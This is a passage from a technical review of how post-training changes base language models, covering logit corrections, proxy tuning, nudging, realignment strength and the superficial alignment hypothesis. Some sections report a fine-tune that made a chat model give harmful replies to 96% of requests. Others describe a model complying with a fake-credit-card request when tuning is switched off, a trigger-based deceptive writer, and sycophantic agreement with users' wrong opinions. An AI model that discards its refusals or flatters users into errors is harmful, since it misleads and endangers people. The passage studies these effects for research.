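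The correction recovered less of the chat version's gain in mathematics for two other models, with 25% for Mistral-7B and 38% for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, it recovered about 74% of the gain for both. Toxicity again fell to zero. Mistral's rate of harmful replies fell from 92% to 12%, compared with 6% for its chat version.

For Llama-2, the corrected model's next-token predictions are almost identical to the chat model's over roughly the first ten tokens, where the base model differs most from the chat model. Later in the response, the corrected model's predictions still differ from the chat model's in ways that output-layer corrections cannot remove.

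The corrected model can still make arithmetic mistakes. In one of the mathematics problems, a customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model just adds the three prices and answers $203. The corrected model opens with "To find the total cost", as the chat model does, and correctly works out the three amounts as $204, $160 and $330. It then adds them up to $894, while the chat model gets the right total of $694.

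Given the chat model's solution up to the point where the chat model writes "6", the base model assigns a higher probability to "8". To fix this, the output layer would have to raise "6" above "8" here, but not in a similar sum whose answer is in the 800s. It can do so only if the base network has already computed the leading digit and stored it in a form that a linear map can extract.

Chen and colleagues take the slip as a sign that chat tuning also improves reasoning and the use of context. A single wrong digit is weak evidence for this, since the base model may have assigned 6 almost as high a probability as 8. Another of their examples is harder to explain that way. A man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the corrected model answers 180 metres instead of 540 because it ignores how often he runs. In a third example, the change in style is enough to produce the correct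 answer. The base model adds up the wrong numbers when counting an alarm clock's rings, while the corrected model takes the steps in order and reaches the right answer, 22.

The output layer fits only the model it was trained on, because another model's internal states have a different format. To make a correction that could transfer between models, Chen and colleagues trained a second matrix that takes the base model's logits as input. They kept only the highest logits and set the rest to zero, since the low ones behave more like noise and differ between models. They trained this matrix on Llama-2-7B and attached it to Llama-2-13B. There it eliminated the most harmful replies, raised the TruthfulQA score from 23% to 55% (the same gain as from the 13B model's own retrained output layer), and raised the mathematics score from 6.6% to 16.8%.

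The same kind of matrix can restore refusals. A short fine-tuning run made the chat version of Llama-2-7B give maximally harmful replies to 96% of harmful requests. Attaching the matrix cut that rate to 8%. MMLU accuracy fell by only one point, so the repaired model was not simply refusing everything.

### Borrowing the correction from a smaller model

A richer correction is the method by which Mitchell and colleagues reweight a large base model with the help of a small chat model and its base. They call it emulated fine-tuning, and in terms of logits it is

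z(large base) + z(small chat) − z(small base).

They illustrate it with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Here is how it could work, with invented probabilities:

| Next token | Small base | Small chat | Ratio | Large base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| his year of birth | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| a wrong city | 0.30 | 0.54 | 1.80 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.44 | 1.47 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

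The small chat model has learned to answer with a place but often picks the wrong one. The large base model ranks the correct place above other places, but it gives the year a higher probability than any of them. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the ratio combines the small model's shift towards places with the large model's information about which place is correct.

Mitchell and colleagues tested this with models from the Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon families, on everyday requests and on questions from a Reddit forum. Adding a small model's difference to a large base model closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small chat model and the large one. Adding a large model's difference to a small base model mainly improved helpfulness. So the effect of chat tuning varies slightly with model size, and a small model's difference lacks some of what makes a large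 chat model helpful. GPT-4 judged both accuracy and helpfulness. Crowdworkers agreed with it only 61% of the time on whether a reply contained a factual error, although closer checks of the disagreements mostly favoured GPT-4.

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) applied the same formula to standard benchmarks under the name proxy tuning. It corrected Llama-2-70B with the difference between the 7B chat and base models.

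| Test | 70B base | 7B chat | 70B base + difference | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Grade-school maths | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| TruthfulQA, own words | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% |
| Toxic replies | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On average, the difference closes 88% of the gap between the 70B base and chat models, and 91% of the gap between the 13B models. However, the small chat model closes most of that gap on its own. If we measure from the small chat model's scores, as Mitchell and colleagues do, the combination closes 70% of the remaining gap on open-ended instructions, 31% in mathematics and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. On open-ended TruthfulQA, the combination beats the large chat model, mainly because its answers are more often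 true.

The reward tilt suggests one reason for the weaker results in mathematics. A token's weight under the tilt includes a look-ahead, so the small model's weights reflect how well the small model would finish. Suppose a good ending has ten times the weight of a bad one, and the small model reaches a good ending 10% of the time with algebra and 30% of the time by guessing. Its weights then favour guessing by a factor of about 2. If the large model would succeed 80% of the time with algebra and 30% of the time by guessing, its own weights would favour algebra by a factor of about 2. Adding the small model's difference would therefore shift the large model towards guessing, even though it would succeed more often with algebra.

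### Choosing the strength at every token

One can also multiply the difference by a number α before adding it. In proxy tuning, a larger α made Llama-2's answers to TruthfulQA more truthful, but the share of informative answers peaked at α = 0.4. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that stronger tuning makes the model decline to answer more often.

Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Giant's Shoulders*, choose a new α at every token. They assume that tuning should move the large model's distribution as far as it moves the small one's. They therefore search for the α that puts the large model's corrected distribution as far from its original as the small tuned model's distribution is from the small untuned model's, measured by KL divergence in both directions.

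The experiments covered five tasks, in most cases with a small model fine-tuned for that task. The average score of Llama-2-13B rose from 29.9 to 46.1, compared with 44.4 for a fixed α and 47.8 for full fine-tuning of the large model. The paper reports that this closes 96.4% of the gap, but that figure is the ratio of 46.1 to 47.8. The gain is about 90% of the distance between the base model's score and the fully fine-tuned model's. When several specialist models covered all the tasks together, the same calculation gives about 19%, where the paper reports 86.3%.

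A weak small model can make a large one worse. When the difference came from TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the 13B model's accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell from 46% to 31% with a fixed α and to 37% with the adaptive α. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 51% to 40% and 48%, respectively.

### Transferring the effect of reinforcement learning

The formula also works for models trained with RLVR. In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took the difference between the outputs of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and added it to the outputs of the 32-billion-parameter base model. This raised the larger model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, from 68.6% to 80.7%. The small trained model scored 78.2% alone, and the large model scored 81.3% after its own reinforcement learning.

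The gap was larger on the harder AIME 2024 problems, where the combination scored 18.3%, compared with 14.4% for the small trained model and 27.6% for the large one. Applying the difference from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model raised the 70-billion-parameter base model's score from 56.1% to 82.2% on grade-school problems, but only from 26.2% to 33.1% on MATH500. Part of these gains may come from the decoding method, because the base models always chose their most likely token while the other models sampled.

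*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) uses a small reasoning model in the same way to get long chains of reasoning from a large model that doesn't otherwise produce them, and *ProxyThinker* (2025) does so for questions about images. These tests extend the method beyond Llama-2, but they don't show how well it would work with the chat models of late 2026, whose training has been different and often much longer.

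### Why transfer doesn't make the correction simple

The difference that chat tuning makes to one model's outputs is also useful on another model, even though the two networks have different sizes and internal states. Much of what tuning changes must therefore depend more on the text and vocabulary than on the particular network. The fact that chat tuning is additive for a single model is not evidence for this, because any chat model is a reweighting of its base.

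That still doesn't show that the correction is simple, since it takes two more networks to compute it. Liu, Han and colleagues point out that the formula can also be grouped as

z(small chat) + [z(large base) − z(small base)].

Read this way, the sum is a complete chat model plus a correction for the benefits of scale. Both groupings give the same result, so the method's success can't show that the base model supplies the substance and the chat model only a light adjustment.

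Chen and colleagues and Liu, Han and colleagues report the same mathematics scores for the base and chat versions of Llama-2-13B, so their results allow a rough comparison of simple and complicated corrections. The base model solves 6.6% of the problems and the chat model solves 32.4%. The logit matrix fitted on the 7B model raises the base model's score to 16.8%, a retrained output layer raises it to 22.6%, and the difference between the two 7B networks raises it to 26.4%. These scores understate the advantage of using the networks, because the logit matrix and the output layer were both fitted partly on problems from the same dataset.

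Output-side corrections can also carry much more than style. Liu, Han and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model on solutions that end with four hash signs and the answer. When they added the resulting change in its output scores to those of larger base models, more than 99.7% of the outputs ended the same way, which the base models hardly ever do on their own. They also trained a small model on news articles and used the change in its scores to adjust GPT-3.5's choice among four options in questions about recent events. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. The adjustment changed only four probabilities per question, but it contained facts that may not have been in GPT-3.5's training data.

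When the small model has learned much that its base didn't know, the large base model may add little. Code Llama, a 7B model with extensive further training on programs, solved 68.9% of a set of Python problems within ten attempts. Adding its output difference from its base to the outputs of Llama-2-13B gave 65.7%, worse than the small model alone. Doing the same with Llama-2-70B gave 70.7%, far below the 89.2% of a 70B model that had received the training itself.

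### Inserting a few words

Logit differences change the probabilities at every position, including those where the base model needs no help. Nudging, the method that Fei and colleagues built on their finding that base models are unsure where chat models differ, intervenes only at some positions:

1. The large base model writes until its top token has a probability below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4.
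2. A small chat model reads the text so far and supplies the next word.
3. The base model continues from there.
4. If the small chat model would end the reply within the next few tokens when called on, the program adds its ending and stops.

A simple function of the base model's probabilities determines where to intervene, and a second network determines what to write there and when to stop. The table gives average scores across 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, all without worked examples in the prompt.

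| Large base + small chat | Large base | Small chat | Nudged | Large chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 70B + 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2, 27B + 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo, 7B + 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

In most tests, the small chat model supplied about 10% of the words, mostly openings such as "Great", list numbers and linking words. The base model supplied most of the facts and calculations. On a task that requires joining the last letters of several words, the base model Gemma-2-27B scored 6.7% and the 2B chat model 4.7%, but together they scored 86.0%, slightly above the large chat model.

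Nudging also beat proxy tuning by 5 to 10 points in every model family when Fei and colleagues compared them on 200 questions from each test. One possible reason is that nudging leaves the base model's confident predictions alone. In a calculation, the base model may be almost certain of the next digit, and adding a weaker model's logits there can only introduce errors or change nothing. With Llama-2 on grade-school mathematics, nudging reached 46.2%, close to the chat model's 48.5%.

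Nudging passes words between the base and chat models rather than logits, so they don't need the same vocabulary. With nudging from Llama-2-7B's chat version, Gemma-2-27B's score on grade-school mathematics rose from 6.7% to 65.3%, compared with 48.5% for Llama-2's largest chat model. Results improved a lot with a larger base model but hardly at all with a larger chat model.

These results support the view that much of the ability was already in the base model. But the low starting scores exaggerate how much nudging adds, because a base model that ignores the question fails even if it could have answered. Fei and colleagues also leave open how well nudging works for instructions with many parts, or for skills such as advanced mathematics that developers now train separately.

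### Turning the correction up and down

With a chat model and its own starting model, one can scale the difference to imitate a stronger or weaker KL penalty. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, derive this from the reward tilt. If p is the reference model and q the ideal result of tuning with penalty strength β, then

q(λ)(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) × [q(y|x) / p(y|x)]^λ

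is the ideal result of tuning with strength β/λ. The ratio q/p is proportional to exp(r/β), so raising it to the power λ gives exp(λr/β). Nobody needs to know the reward.

In the wine stain example, the base model gave a further question a probability of 0.70, a vague answer 0.25 and a clear answer 0.05. Tuning with β = 1 changed these to 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42. Setting λ = 2 squares the ratio of tuned to base probability for each response and, after normalisation, gives 0.03, 0.08 and 0.89, the same probabilities that tuning with β = 0.5 would have produced.

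Like emulated fine-tuning, the method works token by token in practice. The logits become

λ z(chat) + (1 − λ) z(reference).

At λ = 0 this is the reference model, and at λ = 1 it is the chat model. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the tuning, and values above 1 exaggerate it.

The token-level version isn't exact because it scales the look-ahead along with the reward. In the example of replies that open with "First" or "Well", tuning raised the probability of "First" from 0.5 to 0.83. Doubling the strength changes the weighting of good endings from 10:1 to 100:1, which should raise that probability to 0.89, but the token-level version squares the token's ratio and raises it to 0.96. Liu, Guo and colleagues still report that models adjusted this way behave very much like models retrained with the corresponding penalty.

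Zephyr-7B's response to a request for instructions on making a fake credit card changes with λ. At λ = 0, the model complies. At 1/6, it expresses disapproval but offers a general overview, and at 1 it warns against the idea. At 10, it still objects, but words run together and the text begins to lose coherence. A difference learned in training is evidently reliable only over a limited range of λ.

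In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on newer models that had gone through SFT and then DPO. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares replies to difficult requests, λ = 2 raised the win rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 26.2% to 36.3% and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 45.5% to 58.0%. For these two models, DPO training had therefore stopped short of the strength the judge preferred. The win rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 15.6% to 9.9%, so exaggerating the difference can lower performance even at λ = 2. A higher win rate may also partly reflect the judge's preference for certain kinds of reply.

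Zhu and colleagues also scaled the effect of reinforcement learning on a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They combined its logits with those of a version that had learned to solve mathematics problems more accurately and with shorter reasoning, then trained the original model to imitate the mixture. The new model used 17% fewer tokens than the original at λ = 0.5, 42% fewer at λ = 2 and 51% fewer at λ = 10. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% in the original model to 41% at λ = 1.5, then fell back to 30% at λ = 10.

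## How much data, text and code the change takes

Researchers have also asked how little they need to add to a base model to get chat behaviour, counting training examples, words of prompt or bytes of code. Their results are the main evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, but the additions can act anywhere in the network, so even a small one can change much more than the outputs.

### A thousand examples

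Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, about 750,000 tokens in all, without preference tuning. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts vary widely, but the responses are all written in the style of a helpful assistant.

Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. They preferred LIMA's reply or saw no clear difference in 43% of the comparisons with GPT-4, 58% of those with Google's Bard and 65% of those with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also outperformed the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from another dataset. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, ratings stayed flat as the number of Stack Exchange examples grew 16-fold,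 but filtering the examples for quality raised ratings by half a point on a six-point scale.

A few examples made a large difference. In ten test conversations, LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns, since its training set had no dialogues with more than one turn. After the researchers added 30 such dialogues, it failed on 1 of 46. LIMA was less reliable on safety. After training on 13 refusals or partial refusals, it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

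*The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a forum post, objects that Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks and never defined how good a "sufficiently" tuned model has to be. It also argues that a small set of good examples is as consistent with a deceptive writer, who behaves well until some trigger appears, as with an honest one. But a large set has the same weakness if it never includes the trigger, so the objection applies to learning from examples in general.

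LIMA's training also complicates the argument that SFT should preserve calibration. As training continued, the quality of the model's replies improved, but its loss on held-out Stack Exchange answers rose. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose the final version by looking at its replies, and the version they chose was not the best at predicting the held-out answers.

### Three examples in a prompt

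Lin and colleagues put a fixed text of 1,011 tokens before every question, without changing the model's weights. The text contains general instructions for an assistant and three questions with example answers, on renewable energy, a detective's interrogation and how to torture a friend who stole money. The answers open by engaging with the question, often use a numbered list and close with a summary. In the third answer, the assistant declines to help and offers other advice.

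GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated replies to 1,000 test requests from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The prompt raised Llama-2-7B's average score from 2.90 to 4.33, while its chat version scored 4.47. Examples with plain answers raised it only to 3.18, so the style of the example answers mattered a great deal. With the stronger base models, prompting scored higher than tuning, at 4.63 against 4.44 for Mistral-7B and 4.74 against 4.67 for Llama-2-70B. Lin and colleagues still expect tuning to be necessary for tasks such as coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

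Later tests were less favourable. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested the same prompt on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates the answers to a question and a follow-up from 1 to 10. The official chat model had the higher average score in all nine pairs. The table shows five of them.

| Base model | Prompted, first turn | Chat, first turn | Prompted, second turn | Chat, second turn |
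|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Prompting beat the chat model on the first turn only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It did worse on the second turn, probably because each example in the prompt has only one question and one answer. Rewriting the examples as two-turn dialogues raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding single-turn examples improved first-turn scores until the prompt had about 10 to 30, after which the scores levelled off below the chat model's.

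Part of the improvement came from adjusting the model's outputs. Lin and colleagues always took the most likely token (a temperature of zero) and applied a repetition penalty, much like Hewitt and colleagues' repetition rule. With these settings and no examples, a newer version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with the full prompt and 8.06 for the chat model. The base model's score depended heavily on the temperature, while the chat model's barely changed. On this test, the temperature and repetition penalty therefore achieved most of what the prompt did.

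Zhao and colleagues also varied what the three examples contained.

| Content of the examples | Mistral-7B v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Answers matched with the wrong questions | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Answers alone worked almost as well as complete question-and-answer pairs, which resembles the result of response tuning. Mismatched pairs do harm because they are evidence that replies in this document don't fit their questions.

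On the first turn of a conversation, prompting and fine-tuning scored almost the same on Mistral-7B when given equal numbers of examples, up to 50. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting scored higher with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match prompting's best score. On the second turn, fine-tuning was clearly better for both models, even though both methods used single-turn examples.

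### Imitating a chat model's answers

A prompted base model could get high ratings without writing what its chat version would have written. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the responses directly, using 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and Mistral models and 484 open-ended questions from two sets. They measured similarity as the number of word stems two responses share, divided by the number that occur in either.

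Llama-2's chat responses resembled each other much more than its base responses did, but they were also longer and often combined points that the base model made in separate samples. On disputed questions, the base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat model more often presented both sides. When a base response contained something that the chat response lacked, that content was usually not very helpful.

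They then tried to make the base model imitate the chat model by prompting it with the chat model's answers to other questions. The most successful prompts also included a short summary of the chat model's answer to the question being asked. On one set of questions, the closest of five base responses had an average similarity of 0.33 to the chat response, compared with 0.34 between two chat responses. On the other set, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

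This is weaker than "as similar as chat responses are to each other" suggests. The comparison favours the base model by setting the best of five attempts against an average over pairs. The summary also supplies much of the content, so the base model doesn't have to choose which points to make. The experiment shows that a base model can write such answers when given strong hints, but not how likely it is to write them without hints. A reweighting has to make these answers probable without the hints, and the summary shows how much information that may take for each question.

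### Performance that keeps rising with more data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested whether a few examples are enough for tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that require several facts. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law,

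P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b is a constant for each model and task.

A power law can support either side of the dispute. If b is 5, going from 100 to 10,000 examples multiplies accuracy by 100^(1/5), or about 2.5. The first 100 examples therefore provide about 40% of the accuracy reached at 10,000, and the other 9,900 provide the remaining 60%, with each further gain taking many more examples than the last. The law must eventually fail, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

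Raghavendra and colleagues made a more informative comparison, using datasets of equal size. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on either the 1,000 LIMA examples or 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of new problems and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version's replies in 84.4% of comparisons and the mathematics version's in 0.24%. A judge's preference for chat-like replies can therefore hide a large difference in correctness, which is a reason to distrust the win rates in the early evidence for the hypothesis.

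They also sorted the mistakes by type. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. Total mistakes in mathematics correlated slightly more closely with reasoning errors (r² = 0.98) than with formatting errors (r² = 0.93), but this adds little, because with only four versions of the model, any two quantities that both fall will correlate strongly.

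These results count against the claim that alignment teaches only style, but not against reweighting, which can also favour correct answers.

### Measuring the change as a program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues make the two sides comparable by measuring every intervention in bits. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define the task's complexity as

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can read θ.

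A program with access to a good model might only have to supply a prompt to solve 90% of grade-school mathematics problems. Without a model, the program would presumably have to be very long, because it would need to handle English as well as arithmetic.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers built many programs and recorded the best score at each length. The programs are Python scripts, and the standard libraries don't count towards their length. Each script supplies a prompt, fine-tunes the model on stored examples or adds a small set of extra weights called an adapter.

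The scripts store text compressed using the model's own predictions. A token that the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is its cross-entropy loss measured in bits. At an average of 2 bits per token, Lin and colleagues' prompt would take about 250 bytes and the LIMA dataset about 190 kilobytes.

The experiments used SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. Most started from checkpoints at the end of the first training stage, before Olmo 3's midtraining on instruction data. On grade-school mathematics, the unmodified models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A 545-byte (4,358-bit) program raised the larger Olmo 3's score to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that.

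In English-to-French translation, 499 bytes raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. On IFEval, which tests whether replies follow instructions that a program can check, all three models needed slightly more than 1.25 megabytes to reach their best scores. Prompts generally gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths and adapters at the longest.

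Under this framework, both sides can be right, because a few hundred bytes can produce most of the gain while the last few points may take far more information. Raghavendra and colleagues' rising curves then show how complexity grows with the target score, and whether the change counts as superficial depends on that target.

Post-training lets a model reach high scores with a much shorter program. The pre-trained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score in mathematics and 3.1 megabytes to reach its best on IFEval. The pre-trained SmolLM3 kept improving in mathematics until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, neither model improved much with programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes, and their best scores were higher. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

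The gigabyte figure is probably a loose upper limit. It is about the size of SmolLM3's 3 billion weights at two bytes each, so the program seems to contain a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. A program that stored the training data and repeated the fine-tuning could be much shorter, since the largest dataset in the study takes under 4 megabytes. Both models' post-training included training data for the mathematics and IFEval tests, which may explain part of the sharp drop in program length.

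### Why small does not mean output-side

The shortest programs in this study do not adjust the model's outputs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried retraining only the output layer, the correction that Chen, Perin and colleagues had used to measure superficial knowledge. On the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, this gave programs that were long and inaccurate compared with the alternatives. Llama-2-7B's output layer is about 260 megabytes, whereas a useful prompt can fit in a few hundred bytes. A very short program can therefore change a model in ways that are hard to imitate by adjusting its outputs.

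A prompt has this advantage because it can use the whole network. At every layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, so the prompt can affect each step of the computation that produces the logits. For example, "White" is the answer both to a question about the colour of snow and to one about the surname of Betty, an actress in *The Golden Girls*. With the prompt "Answer in French", the first answer should become "Blanc" and the second should stay the same. The prompt can draw on the French the network already knows, whereas a function of the logits would have to contain a French dictionary and could tell the two cases apart only by slight differences in their logits.

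There is still a sense in which a prompt reweights responses. If c is the prompt, x the question and y the response, an ideal predictor of text would give roughly

p(y|c,x) = p(y|x) × p(c|x,y) / p(c|x).

The weight on a response measures how much more likely that response makes the opening c. Suppose a base model answers a question 5% of the time, and pages where the question is answered are 1,000 times as likely to open with three example answers as pages where it isn't. A prompt containing those three examples then raises the share of answers to 98%. This is the prior correction again, and it may explain why example answers work so well. But finding the weights for a new question requires running the network with the prompt in place.

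The chat template is an even shorter piece of text. *As a Language Model* (2026) finds that adding it switches how a model refers to itself, and that pushing the model's internal state in a particular direction reproduces the switch. Adding a vector v to the final state, just before the output layer W, would change the logits by the same amounts, Wv, in every context, like a bias for each token. If the vector is added at an earlier layer, it passes through the rest of the network, so its effect on the logits can vary with context.

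### Strengthening what the base model already has

Tuning can also strengthen components inside the network. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied science questions that a model answers correctly until the user states a wrong opinion, which the model then agrees with. They ran the model with and without the opinion, then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run without the opinion into the run with it. A score of 0 means the copy changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the model's preference for the right answer.

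In Llama-3.1-8B's chat version, a small group of attention heads in the first half of the network carries the user's opinion, and a later group retrieves the answer. The base model has both groups, and it shares seven of the ten most important early heads and nine of the ten most important late heads with the chat model. The average score of the chat model's top ten early heads rose from 0.051 in the base model to 0.116, while the average for the late heads hardly changed (0.117 and 0.118). Tuning seems to have increased the opinion's influence on answer retrieval without changing the retrieval itself.

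The score measures these heads' share of the total shift. That share is larger in the chat model, but the shift itself may not have doubled. The researchers used the chat template only with the chat model, so the template may explain part of the increase. They compared only one pair of models.

Such a change resembles a simple rescaling, but it acts inside the network. Suppose a chat model gives answer B a probability of 70% in two conversations, in one because of what it learned in training and in the other because the user said B was right. A calibrator that uses only the answer probabilities must treat both cases alike, but switching off an opinion head can affect the two cases differently. On questions where a user's wrong opinion had always changed the chat model's answer, removing a single head restored the right answer in up to 44% of cases. With the head removed and no opinion stated,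 the model still answered at least 94% of the same questions correctly.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the weight changes directly in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*. They used DPO on small synthetic tasks to train adapters, which add a matrix with at most 64 independent components to each attention and feed-forward matrix. The original weights stayed fixed, and the output layer had no adapter. They then split each added matrix into its 16 largest components and the rest, and loaded the two parts separately.

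One training set favoured short, direct solutions, and the other favoured solutions with several steps. The table gives accuracy on tasks like those in training and on less familiar ones.

| Part of the update loaded | Direct, familiar | Direct, unfamiliar | Stepwise, familiar | Stepwise, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 8.6% | 16.1% | 8.6% |
| All | 22.6% | 6.3% | 21.0% | 1.3% |
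| 16 largest components | 0.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% | 17.5% |
| Remaining components | 15.7% | 8.9% | 15.9% | 8.3% |

The remaining components do almost nothing alone, but applying only the largest ones pushes accuracy on familiar tasks far below that of the untouched model. In the stepwise case, the largest components alone also do much better than the full update on unfamiliar tasks. The largest components therefore have the strongest effect, but they are not a weaker version of the whole update. These results don't prove that the components interact inside the network, because accuracy can change this way even when their effects on the logits add up.

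Restricting the update during training had a similar result. When the researchers kept only the 16 largest components after every step, average accuracy on familiar tasks in the stepwise case rose from 13.9% to 19.8%, compared with 32.5% for unrestricted training. When they instead removed the 16 largest after every step, accuracy didn't change, perhaps because nothing was left that could grow. The models and tasks were small, and the researchers don't settle whether updates to all of a model's weights have the same structure.

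## Targets that reweighting does not reach

Output corrections fall short for three reasons. The right correction can depend on the context, the right response can be too rare to find, or tuning may already have removed the variety that a user wants back. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

### Two prompts that need opposite corrections

Suppose every token has a fixed weight w. For two tokens a and b, the new odds after a prompt x are

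q(a|x) / q(b|x) = [w(a) / w(b)] × p(a|x) / p(b|x).

Because the bracket doesn't depend on x, no fixed weights can raise the odds of a against b after one prompt and lower them after another. The odds rise after every prompt if the bracket is above 1 and fall after every prompt if it is below 1.

Suppose a base model is equally likely to open its reply with "Sure" or "Sorry", whether the request is "How do I kill a Python process?" or "How do I kill my neighbour's dog?" An assistant should prefer "Sure" by 19 to 1 after the first request and "Sorry" by 19 to 1 after the second. Fixed weights give the same odds after both, so the best choice is to keep the odds even. The average log loss is then 0.69, compared with 0.20 for the target odds.

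Adding a temperature doesn't help when two prompts start with the same odds, because any combination of a temperature and fixed weights changes both in the same way. A temperature can move odds in opposite directions if they start on opposite sides of even, as when a temperature of 0.5 turns 2:1 into 4:1 and 1:2 into 1:4. A linear map of the logits can separate two prompts with equal odds if the other logits carry the relevant information. The retrained output layer that added three amounts to $894 instead of $694 may have lacked that information.

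Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to match the gain from RLVR by intervening in the base model's output with fixed rules. Training Qwen3-4B with GRPO had raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model writes "Wait" about six times per solution and also uses the prefix "Re" to begin a check. The base model hardly ever writes "Wait".

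| Change to the base model's output | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Add 2 to the logit of "Re" | 8.5% |
| Add 4 to the logit of "Re" | 8.5% |
| Force "Wait" at a section header that follows a formula | 4.5% |
| Force "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% |
| Same, plus the base model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differ | 14.7% |
| The trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differ | 18.4% |

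Adding 4 to a logit multiplies the token's weight by 55, yet accuracy fell slightly, by an amount within the variation between runs of the same model. Forcing "Wait" cut accuracy by more than half. In another variant, the program forced "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and all 282 solutions with six or more insertions were wrong. Some of those solutions may already have been going badly, but the trained model uses the word about as often and benefits from it.

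Forcing the response to open with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain from RLVR, although this rule depends only on position in the text. Most of the remaining gain required using the trained model's tokens at about 4% of positions. Using the base model's top token at the same positions added little, so knowing which positions to change is not enough. In a sample of successful solutions, three quarters of the replaced tokens were ordinary content words, and only about 3% were openings, pauses or the "Re" prefix. A list of favoured words can't capture these replacements, which fits the finding in *Sparse but Critical* that RLVR changes few positions and that the word alone doesn't determine which ones.

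Weights that depend on context reach such targets. Here, a second network computed them at every position. Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's confidence already ranks the positions where RLVR changes the distribution most, so the hard part is choosing the token at those positions.

### Responses that almost never occur

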